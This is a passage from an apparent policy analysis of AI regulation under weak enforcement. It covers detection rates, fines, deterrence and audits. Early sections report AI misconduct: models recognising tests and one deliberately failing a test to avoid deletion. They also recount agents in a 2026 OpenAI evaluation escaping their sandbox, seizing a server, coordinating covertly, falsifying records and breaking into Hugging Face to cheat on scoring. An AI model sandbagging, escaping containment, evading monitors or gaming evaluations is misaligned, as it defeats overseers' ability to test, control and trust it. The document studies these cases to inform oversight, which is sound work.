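Another problem is that models can recognize when they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AI Security Institute results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of tests, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11%. Its statements therefore gave testers less help in judging whether a result was representative.

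Recognising a test is not the same as hiding something during it. A simple formula separates the two:

**p = s × (1 − a × h)**

Here s is the chance that the test would find the fault in a model behaving as usual, a is the share of tests that the model recognises, and h is the share of recognised tests in which it hides the fault. If s is 60% and a is 80%, then p is 60% when the model never hides the fault, 48% when it hides it in a quarter of the tests it recognises, and 12% when it hides it in all of them. The formula assumes that the model recognises tests for this fault as often as other tests.

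The evidence about a is much better than the evidence about h. O'Brien describes an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which a hidden note told a model that high scorers on a chemistry test would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. So h can be above zero, at least when researchers give the model a strong reason to hide something. The evidence from ordinary tests is less clear. Apollo found little deception when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested.

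One way to estimate h is to suppress the model's awareness and see what changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so a tester with only outside access can't do it. A web page also titled *Evaluation Awareness* summarises such an experiment from the safety documentation of a newer Anthropic model. With its awareness suppressed, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but its rates of deception and power-seeking hardly changed. Its overall rate of misconduct also stayed below that of two earlier models tested without suppression. So for that model, ordinary tests probably understated the risk of misuse more than the risk of deception.

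### What the developers say they cannot see

Access to internals does not guarantee that a regulator will detect problems either, since developers have that access and still miss some. The warning quoted earlier, that Anthropic may deploy models whose behaviour it cannot adequately verify, is addressed to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. In the same filing, Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

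These warnings are weak evidence about p. Investors can sue if a company fails to mention a serious risk, so companies mention as many as they can. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But a company selling shares wants to look safe, and Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the filing plays the danger down.

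A technical note that Anthropic published on 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is more informative because it identifies what is getting harder. Researchers currently catch much misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Lindsey writes that this method may catch less as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

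In response, Anthropic is building monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. It already runs some of these, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A regulator that relies on written reasoning should therefore expect its p to fall with each generation of models, unless these monitors improve quickly enough to compensate.

### The Hugging Face break-in

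The July 2026 break-in left an unusually detailed record of what people noticed and when. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a research model it did not plan to release. Working as agents, they had to exploit flaws in programs while cut off from the internet. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software, and broke into Hugging Face to find clues about how OpenAI would score their work.

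The victim noticed the intrusion first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI system the company uses to sort its security alerts flagged it. Staff told law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, but they did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted them the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

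But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the incident:

- **Around 26 May:** A team saw agents in training exchanging messages through Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, but decided that there was no need to stop it.
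- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they had found.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed, and a day later agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

People at OpenAI detected something wrong three times before the break-in, and each time they left the tests running or soon restarted them. The record suggests that correction failed at least as badly as detection, though the incident is often described as a failure of detection. The two are hard to separate completely, because an alert is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand it. OpenAI reports that the managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

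Since then, OpenAI has extended the software that monitors its models' written reasoning, and it believes this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, and the monitoring depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. Still, the claim suggests that much of the problem was that OpenAI lacked monitoring it could have afforded.

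There is no sign that a public authority noticed anything before the companies did. Two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the problem, The National (2026) still could not establish whether the company had told the White House or the federal agencies. In a case like this, a government's p is little more than the chance that somebody reports the problem.

### What outside investigators could establish

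OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, the independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much a small team can find out with good access. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also reconstructed how the agents had divided the work and why they joined in.

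They used a version of the second-team method to estimate how much they had missed. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find each message's author in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and a little over 90% of those agents' activity. A regulator could, for example, take a random sample of customer complaints and check whether the developer's incident records contain the cause of each one.

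The repeat visits also let the investigators correct a mistake. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received about 1,200 chosen by a broader search, and learned that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was one agent's name. An inspector who visits once and reads what the company has selected may make similar mistakes and have no way to discover them.

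The investigation had limits that a 95% figure does not capture. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

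METR also depends on companies' goodwill. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced how they handled the drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would face less of this pressure.

### Staff, money and time

METR's six-day inspection used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training and whether the planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months.

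The public bodies that might do such work are small. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, within an AI Office that had more than 125 in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute is the best funded, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for the American testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. At METR's rate, computing alone for 25 short investigations would use up that sum. The $84 million the Institute for Progress recommends would cover computing for about 210.

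A regulator may be shorter of time than of money. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in July, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was out by early December. Suppose a thorough examination takes a team six weeks, so an agency with four teams can do about 35 a year. The agency can examine 70% of important models and updates if developers release 50 a year, but only 35% if they release 100. Its overall p is the share of models it examines times the chance that an examination finds the fault. With the 48% from the earlier example, p would fall from 34% to 17% as releases doubled, even if the tests were just as good. An agency could do better by starting with the most dangerous models.

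Examiners need more than money. O'Brien reports that METR, Apollo and the American centre all lack the access they need, including to models' internals, information about training data and developers' own test results. Examiners also need AI tools that will work with dangerous material. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish the victim from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model. METR had the same problem until OpenAI removed the filters for it.

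Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, while agents change what they do from one task to the next. Regulators then learn less from a single inspection about how an agent will behave in the following months. They also find that the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office in a way that could delay intervention when an agent causes trouble.

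### From finding a fault to correcting it

The correction rate depends on whether anyone has the power to order a fix, how long that takes, and whether a fix is still possible by then. These powers differ greatly across the three main jurisdictions.

| | Can an official order a developer to change or withdraw a model? | How soon must the developer report a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Without undue delay under the AI Act; within 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
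| California, SB 53 | No. The attorney general can sue for penalties | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | No. The attorney general can sue for penalties | Within 72 hours |

The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. But the Act sets no deadline for issuing an order, and the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. For other AI systems, a national authority that finds a breach must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correcting it. But the duties such an authority would most often enforce, those for high-risk systems, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. In the United States, the quickest intervention so far, the Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's newest models, was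 not made under these laws.

The July break-in shows how much the deadlines matter. If OpenAI had become legally required on 5 July to report that its agents had taken control of an internal server, a 15-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have required it by 8 July, three days before the attack began. Probably neither state's law would have applied on 5 July, though, since California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, or that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state official who received the report on 8 July would also have had only three days to understand it and no power to stop the tests.

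A developer can quickly correct a model on its own servers once somebody decides to act. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by the 23rd, and stopped training and running the research model on the 25th. But on 29 July it found and shut down another version of the model that it had missed. A regulator should therefore check that a withdrawal is complete before counting the fault as corrected.

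When a developer publishes a model's weights, the timing of detection matters a great deal, because only faults found before release can be corrected with certainty. Suppose inspectors find 40% of dangerous faults, but three-quarters of those only after release. If the developer hosts the model and corrects every fault in time, the rule prevents up to 40% of the harm. If the developer has published the weights, the figure drops to 10%.

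Because models increasingly recognise tests, O'Brien, like others, advises policymakers to put more effort into monitoring models after release. That makes sense for hosted models. But faults in open-weight models mostly cannot be corrected after release, so this shift would take effort away from the stage when they can still be fixed.

### When a low rate supports the futility argument

If p or c is low, the next question is whether anything would raise it. More thorough inspection could close most of the gap in New York. More money would also buy more trials, teams and computing. If H is $200 million a year and c is 50%, raising p from 10% to 30% prevents another $20 million of harm a year, so it would be worth doing if it costs less than $20 million a year.

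A critic may object that governments won't pay for the rule, so p will stay low. That may well be true, but the choice is then between paying for the rule and repealing it, so the objection is the inefficiency argument.

Other rates are low because the regulator lacks access. No number of outside trials will expose the provider that mixes two failing models, but inspecting its records would. A right of entry would also have let METR examine the incidents that OpenAI excluded. A legislature can grant these powers for little money, but developers will object that inspectors could leak trade secrets, and that risk should be included in K.

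Models that hide faults or reason without writing anything down are a harder case. More money and access would help, but nobody yet has a tool that reliably solves the problem. Even if this makes a testing rule futile today, better tools may make it useful within a year, so the rule should be reviewed then rather than repealed now. In the meantime, a weak test can still be worth having. The overstretched agency in the earlier example had a p of 17%. With a c of 50%, it would prevent about 8% of the harm, which is more than the invented rule in the introduction needed to break even (6% before the stakes rose and 1.2% afterwards).

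In the remaining cases, nothing available would help. An inspector cannot enter a small hidden data centre in a hostile state, and no order can retrieve a model's weights once strangers have copied them. If a rule depends on doing either, e is close to zero whatever the budget, unless the rule also deters people from building the hidden site or publishing the weights.

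## Third step: work out whether weak enforcement still changes behaviour

A rule can prevent harm that the regulator never sees, because some developers behave better to avoid a penalty. If this deterrence removes a share d of the harm, and the regulator then finds and corrects faults in what is left, the prevented share is

**e = d + (1 − d) × p × c**

Without deterrence, the overstretched agency in the previous step would prevent about 8% of the harm. If its rule also deterred a fifth of the harm, e would be about 27%. Most of the benefit would then come from faults that never arose, which the agency's record of finding faults would not include. But d can also be zero, and under some conditions a badly designed rule makes firms behave worse.

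### What a violation saves and what it risks

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary economic choice. People do it if it offers them more, on average and allowing for their attitude to risk, than they could get by using their time and money in another way. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this means that it complies when

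**p × F > g**

Here F is the fine and g is what the company saves by violating the rule. Suppose a safety step costs a developer $40 million and the fine for skipping it is $200 million. The developer will take the step only if it thinks the regulator has more than a 20% chance of catching it. If that chance drops to 10%, the fine has to exceed $400 million.

Here, p is the chance that the regulator catches the violation and successfully enforces the penalty. This can be lower than the chance of finding a fault, because an inspector may find dangerous behaviour in a model without being able to show that the developer broke any rule.

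So a fall in detection need not weaken deterrence if the legislature raises the fine to match. Becker went further, arguing that inspectors and courts use up resources, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. If offenders care only about the average penalty, society therefore does best with a tiny chance of catching them and an enormous fine. The case is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a 10% chance of losing $400 million worries them more than a 20% chance of losing $200 million. On this reasoning, a regulator that rarely catches anyone should ask for higher fines before anyone considers repeal.

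Becker had reservations about this policy. American data on seven serious crimes suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his theory, that means they like risk, so pushing p towards zero is no longer the best policy. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. It isn't obvious whether AI developers like risk too. A company racing its rivals with investors' money may accept gambles that an electricity company would refuse. The next step examines the record of real inspections, which is a better guide here than theory.

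A fine also can't take more than a company has. Heyes (2000) calls firms that can't pay the full fine "judgement proof" in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a review of research on pollution rules. A start-up with $50 million in assets faces an expected loss of at most $5 million when p is 10%, however large a fine the law allows. Heyes cites evidence that large American companies moved their environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. A developer could do the same with its most dangerous tests, unless the law makes the parent company pay.

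### The maximum fines in AI laws

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date these penalties take effect. For developers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For prohibited uses of AI, the limit rises to 7% or €35 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

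The table applies these limits to an invented developer with a turnover of $50 billion. It gives the p needed for each maximum fine to deter an expensive violation and a cheap one.

| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | p needed if the violation saves $40 million | p needed if it saves $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | No p is high enough | 50% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | No p is high enough | 50% |
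| New York, later violations | $3 million | No p is high enough | 17% |
| EU, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| EU, prohibited uses | $3.5 billion | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The American fines could not deter the $40 million violation even if the state caught every case, unless a court counted it as dozens of separate violations. But the two state laws mostly require documents and incident reports, which cost far less than $40 million. The laws also penalise a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and a developer could save a lot of money by doing so.

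A developer that doesn't file a required report can save much more than the cost of the paperwork. If reporting an incident would lose it a $40 million contract, a $1 million fine won't make it report.

But a fine is rarely the whole penalty. In Becker's theory, a punishment includes everything the offender loses. Suppose exposure would also cost the developer $300 million in lost business. Then p only has to exceed about 13% to deter a violation worth $40 million. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from publicity, so a regulator gains more by publishing its findings than by seeking a $2 million fine.

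American legislators also chose to set these limits low. SB 53's maximum was $10 million until amendments cut it to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million before a similar cut. Cutting a fine by 90% weakens deterrence as much as cutting p by 90%. To deter a violation that saves $500,000, a $10 million fine needs a p of 5%, while a $1 million fine needs 50%. Anyone who argues that these laws deter too little to be worth keeping therefore has to explain why legislators shouldn't restore the old fines instead.

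Fixed fines also deter less as AI improves. If skipping a safety step lets a developer launch a model a month early, and that month is worth $40 million today and $400 million in two years, the gain from skipping the step rises tenfold. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, though perhaps more slowly than the gain. Under the EU's limits, a developer with a turnover of $100 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which is too little to deter the $40 million violation at any p. The Commission can also fine less than the maximum, and it can fine only intentional or negligent violations.

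### When a higher fine pays for better hiding

Becker's case for very large fines assumes that offenders cannot change their chance of being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, finds that when offenders can spend money to make detection less likely, the highest possible fine is not always best.

The developer in the earlier example saves $40 million by skipping a safety step, with a p of 20%. Suppose it can halve p by spending $15 million on concealment.

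- **With a fine of $100 million**, it expects to lose $20 million, so it skips the step. Concealment would cost more than it saves, so the developer doesn't bother.
- **With a fine of $220 million**, skipping the step openly would cost $44 million on average, and that is too much. But with concealment the total is $37 million, so the developer still skips the step and now hides it.
- **With a fine above $250 million**, even hidden violations cost more than they save, and the developer complies.

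Raising the fine from $100 million to $220 million does not stop the violation, wastes $15 million and halves the regulator's chance of finding the fault in time to correct it. A still higher fine solves the problem for this developer, but a developer that saved $200 million by skipping the step would keep hiding the violation even at a fine of $1 billion. Parker (2007) argues in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* that every penalty calculation should include such costs, and that they are easiest to see in organisations.

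Concealment may take little effort for an AI developer. For example, the developer can keep fewer transcripts or skip a test that would produce a reportable result. This is a reason to require specific tests and records, because omitting them is then a violation that an inspector can easily find.

Heyes reviews several related models, including one of his own in which firms choose how easy their operations are to inspect. More thorough inspections make concealment less useful, so firms become more transparent. More frequent inspections and higher penalties make firms less transparent, and can even increase pollution. The result depends on a thorough inspector being able to see through most concealment. Where that is possible, an agency with four teams should examine some AI models in depth rather than all of them superficially.

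Firms can also fight a penalty after they are caught. Heyes describes a model by the economist Joseph Kambhu in which a firm can spend money either on cleaning up or on lawyers who reduce the fine. A stricter standard increases the fine at stake, so the firm hires more lawyers and cleans up less. This result depends on the fine rising in a straight line with the size of the violation. Two other economists, Clifford Nowell and Jason Shogren, found that higher fines could increase illegal waste dumping if firms can contest enforcement, whereas making legal disposal cheaper always reduced it.

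Making compliance cheaper has the same advantage in AI. Suppose a safety step costs a developer $40 million and the expected penalty for skipping it is $20 million. A government can induce the developer to take the step by raising the penalty enough that the expected penalty exceeds $40 million, or by cutting the cost of the step below $20 million, for instance with free testing facilities. Only the higher penalty gives the developer a new reason to hide non-compliance.

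A regulator that catches few violations can also reward firms for reporting themselves. Heyes describes an analysis by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell in which a firm that reports its own violation pays a smaller but certain penalty. If the fine is $10 million and the chance of being caught, p, is 10%, a firm that stays silent expects to lose $1 million. A regulator that charges $900,000 to firms that come forward keeps nearly all of the deterrence and learns about faults it would have missed nine times out of ten. For AI, the information could be worth more than the fine, because a regulator can't have a fault corrected until it knows about it.

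### When a looser standard delivers more safety

Weak enforcement also affects how strict a rule should be. In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an agency that cannot make everyone comply should usually set a less strict standard than it otherwise would. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) summarises their result and examines what it depends on.

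A small example shows how it works. Let s be the level of safety that the standard requires. Complying costs a firm a × s², where a differs between firms and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A firm that doesn't comply pays an expected penalty E and delivers no safety at all. A firm complies if a × s² is no more than E, so the share of firms that comply is E / s², up to a maximum of 100%. The average safety per firm is s times that share. Once some firms drop out, this equals

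**s × (E / s²) = E / s**

and falls as the standard gets stricter. The best standard is therefore the strictest one that every firm will still meet, which is s = √E.

| Expected penalty, E | Standard, s | Share of firms that comply | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

If better AI halves the chance of catching a violation, the expected penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A government that keeps the old standard then gets an average safety of 0.35, while one that loosens the standard to 0.5 gets 0.5, and one that repeals it gets zero. As long as the expected penalty is above zero, some standard will deliver more safety than none. So in this model, weaker enforcement is a reason to loosen the standard but not to repeal it.

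The comparison leaves out the cost of compliance. When only half the firms meet the stricter standard, they are the half that can do so cheaply, and the average cost per firm is 0.06, compared with 0.125 when every firm meets the looser standard. The looser standard is still better if a unit of safety is worth more than about 0.43 on the same scale, but below that the stricter one is better. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* argues more generally that incomplete enforcement can exempt the firms for which compliance would be most wasteful. That is reassuring only if those firms are not also the most dangerous.

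Jones shows that the advice to loosen the standard depends on the shape of the penalty. In the example, a firm that just misses the standard pays as much as one that makes no effort, so a firm that won't meet the standard has no reason to try. If the expected penalty is instead 0.5 for each unit of shortfall, firms with high costs do part of what the standard requires. Average safety is then 0.51 with the standard at 0.71 and 0.42 with the standard at 0.5, so loosening the standard reduces safety.

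American administrative law contains many penalties that vary in this way, according to Jones. SB 53's penalty also depends on how severe the violation is, but only up to $1 million. A developer whose violation already warrants the maximum faces no larger fine for making it worse. Heyes calls the underlying principle marginal deterrence: once a firm has decided to violate a rule, how far it goes depends on the extra penalty for going further, not on the total penalty.

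### When it is best to do nothing

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, set out conditions under which a government really should leave a harm alone. They assume that a firm facing a penalty can defeat it by such means as bribing or intimidating officials, dragging out the case, or giving money to the officials' political opponents. If this costs less than the penalty, the firm will do it. Let X be the cost of defeating a penalty. Raising a fine above X then achieves nothing, so a rule can change behaviour only if

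**p × X > g**

With a g of $40 million and a p of 20%, X has to exceed $200 million. If the developer can defeat any penalty for $150 million, its expected loss from skipping the safety step is at most $30 million, so it will skip the step however high the fine is. The rule then prevents nothing and leads the developer to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists, or worse. A lower p makes this outcome more likely, since X has to exceed $400 million when p is 10%.

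Even when a rule can change behaviour, Glaeser and Shleifer would keep it only if it prevents enough harm. They assume the regulator can't tell which firms need the precaution, so every firm has to pay for it. For example, a rule might require ten developers to spend $40 million a year each on a safety step. For six of them, the step cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, and for the other four it makes no difference. The rule costs $400 million a year and prevents about one accident every four years, so it is worth having only if an accident would cost more than about $1.7 billion. If the regulator could exempt the four developers that don't benefit, that figure would fall to $1 billion. This is the test e × H > K, with the cost of the unnecessary precautions included in K.

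Between the countries that should do nothing and those whose courts can handle everything, Glaeser and Shleifer find a middle range in which regulation works best. The reason is that regulators can use smaller penalties. In the same example, a developer that pays only after an accident must face a bill of more than $1 billion to be willing to spend $40 million on cutting the risk by four percentage points. If an inspector has a 17% chance of noticing that the step is missing, a fine of about $235 million is enough, and the developer has less reason to fight it. The argument assumes that inspectors notice a missing precaution more often than accidents happen, which is plausible for rare disasters when the precaution is easy to check. (Liability has other strengths and weaknesses, which belong to the seventh step.)

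As a company grows, it saves more by violating a rule, but the cost of defeating a penalty doesn't rise in proportion. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why the United States created regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917, when railroads and trusts had become too powerful for the courts. If AI developers keep growing, the same reasoning supports first moving from lawsuits to regulation, and eventually giving up on both unless the state makes penalties harder to defeat.

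Their examples from the 1990s show both outcomes. Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992 that could not stand up to large enterprises. Instead, it listed small firms such as bakeries, which often had to pay bribes to get off the lists. Poland created an independent commission to enforce strict securities rules, and its stock market developed quickly. The Czech Republic, which had a similar income per head, relied on its courts, and its securities markets collapsed amid widespread fraud.

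*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that powerful interests can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulators can be captured, but think this was the lesser problem in the period they studied. On either view, someone who uses their model to argue for repealing an AI rule needs evidence that developers can defeat penalties cheaply. Whether developers can do so depends much more on how independent officials and courts are than on how capable the AI systems are.

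### Rules that apply only to the companies that adapt a model

In the older models, a single firm decides how much safety to provide. AI products often involve two firms, one that trains a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for, say, hospitals or banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety standard imposed only on the second firm can make the final product less safe.

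A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose customers pay 2 for each unit of safety in the final product, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.5 units, so the product has 1 unit of safety and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose a rule requires the adapting company to deliver safety of at least 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The developer stops investing in safety, because the adapting company will have to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the adapting company's falls to 0.09, and safety drops from 1 to 0.9. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety in this way. A minimum somewhat above 1 would raise it.

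If the rule covers both companies, everyone can gain. Suppose the developer has to provide at least 0.6 and the final product has to reach 1.2. Each company then adds 0.6 and earns 0.84, which is more than either earned without a rule. Both had been investing too little because half of the revenue from any improvement went to the other company. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its share.

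In Laufer and colleagues' larger example, with one developer and three adapting companies, a minimum safety standard for the adapters alone lowered safety for two of the three. They find this effect whenever the developer would have invested something in safety without the rule and the adapter would have made a profit. Their model assumes that customers pay for safety. It also assumes that both companies obey the rule, so "weak" in the paper's title means a low standard, not poor enforcement.

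The two problems can still combine. If a government loosens a standard because it can't enforce the old one, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser would usually advise, it might move the standard from a level that raises safety to one that lowers it. The risk is greatest for rules on the use of AI in areas such as hiring and medicine if the developer of the underlying model has no duties of its own.

### Audits and compliance on paper

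Enforcement can also look successful while changing very little. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a customer and chooses how much evidence to make available and how much to spend on reducing harm. Penalties depend on evidence, some of which comes from the customer's own monitoring. But a customer that would find it expensive to switch suppliers gains little from monitoring, because it can't credibly threaten to leave. The seller then provides only the documents that buyers require and reduces harm less than it should. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

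In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing about it. They compare three situations:

- **Switching is expensive and nobody audits independently.** The chance of harm falls to 37%, so the seller prevents a little over a third of it.
- **Switching is much cheaper.** The customer monitors more, and the chance of harm falls to 27%.
- **Switching is cheaper and independent auditors have strong access.** The chance of harm falls to zero, and the customer no longer needs to monitor at all.

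Auditors make the larger difference, and they need less access than the example gives them. The example sets audit capacity at 1, but in the model about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm, even if customers were completely locked in.

That result assumes that the seller can't obstruct the auditors, that the regulator acts on what they find, and that the penalty is large, which in the example means equal to the harm. With a penalty a tenth of that size, the same strong audits would prevent only about 23% of the harm. On this model, the effect of the audits planned in Illinois will depend heavily on what happens to a developer that fails one. If the only consequence is a fine of $1 million, better evidence may change little unless customers or investors also react to it.

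### Firms that learn where the line is

Glaeser and Shleifer favour clear rules that an inspector can check quickly, because these raise p. But firms can also see from a clear rule exactly how far they can go. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms, which find profitable strategies by trial and error and copy successful competitors. Their options range from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it.

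The share of firms that ended up just inside the legal limit was 37% under a vague rule and 41% under a precise, machine-readable one, while an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. The regulator measured a larger increase in the share of firms, from 28% to 40%, partly because a precise rule makes it easier to see which firms are near the limit. A regulator that sees firms clustering near a new threshold should therefore check whether their conduct has changed or only the quality of the data.

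He then tried several remedies. Updating the rule in response to harm lowered the index only to 0.194, and firms continued to gather near the new limit. Combining partly random audits with checks on actual harm lowered it to 0.177 without increasing the number of audits. Most of that reduction came from the checks on harm. When He removed them, the index rose to 0.197, whereas removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. Auditing more often, without either measure, left it at 0.196.

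The best precise rule in the simulation therefore did about as well as the vague rule, so precision alone did not reduce harm. That doesn't make vague rules preferable, since they are harder to obey and to enforce consistently. He also invented the numbers rather than fitting the model to a real industry, and he assumed that strategies close to the limit are cheaper and tend to do more harm. Faster learning went with less harm in these simulations, although one might expect AI to make the problem worse by helping firms learn faster. More copying between firms went with more harm.

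A threshold based on revenue is harder to evade than one based on computing power. A developer can redesign a training run to use slightly less computation, but few companies will turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Both state laws now apply their main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York previously used a computing threshold.

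The most effective of He's remedies works only if harm occurs often enough to measure. A regulator can check whether a hiring tool rejects more women, or whether fraud increases after a model's release, and can start an inspection even if the developer has met every formal requirement. There are no such figures for a catastrophe that may never have happened. The regulator has to rely on near misses, such as the agents' escapes from OpenAI's test systems in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and it will hear about those only if developers have a reason to report them.

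## Fourth step: compare with earlier regulators who were outmatched

Any estimate of e, the share of harm that an AI rule prevents, is partly a guess. One way to check it is to look at how earlier regulators fared against industries that knew more or moved faster than they did. Their record is also evidence on whether violators respond more to the chance of being caught or to the size of the penalty, a question from the last step.

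### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages. Companies could usually export only products with short keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess.

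The controls dated from the Cold War and became a serious burden once encryption was a normal part of web browsers, as Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* explains. In 1993 the National Security Agency announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities decrypt them. Officials also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

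The government then eased its controls in stages, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes. It relaxed them for financial institutions and for products that let the authorities recover a key. In 1998 it relaxed them for 56-bit products generally, and for stronger products sold to certain customers, such as insurers. The rules of January 2000 allowed most customers outside "terrorist countries" to buy products with keys of any length, after a technical review. Industry saw these rules as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000).

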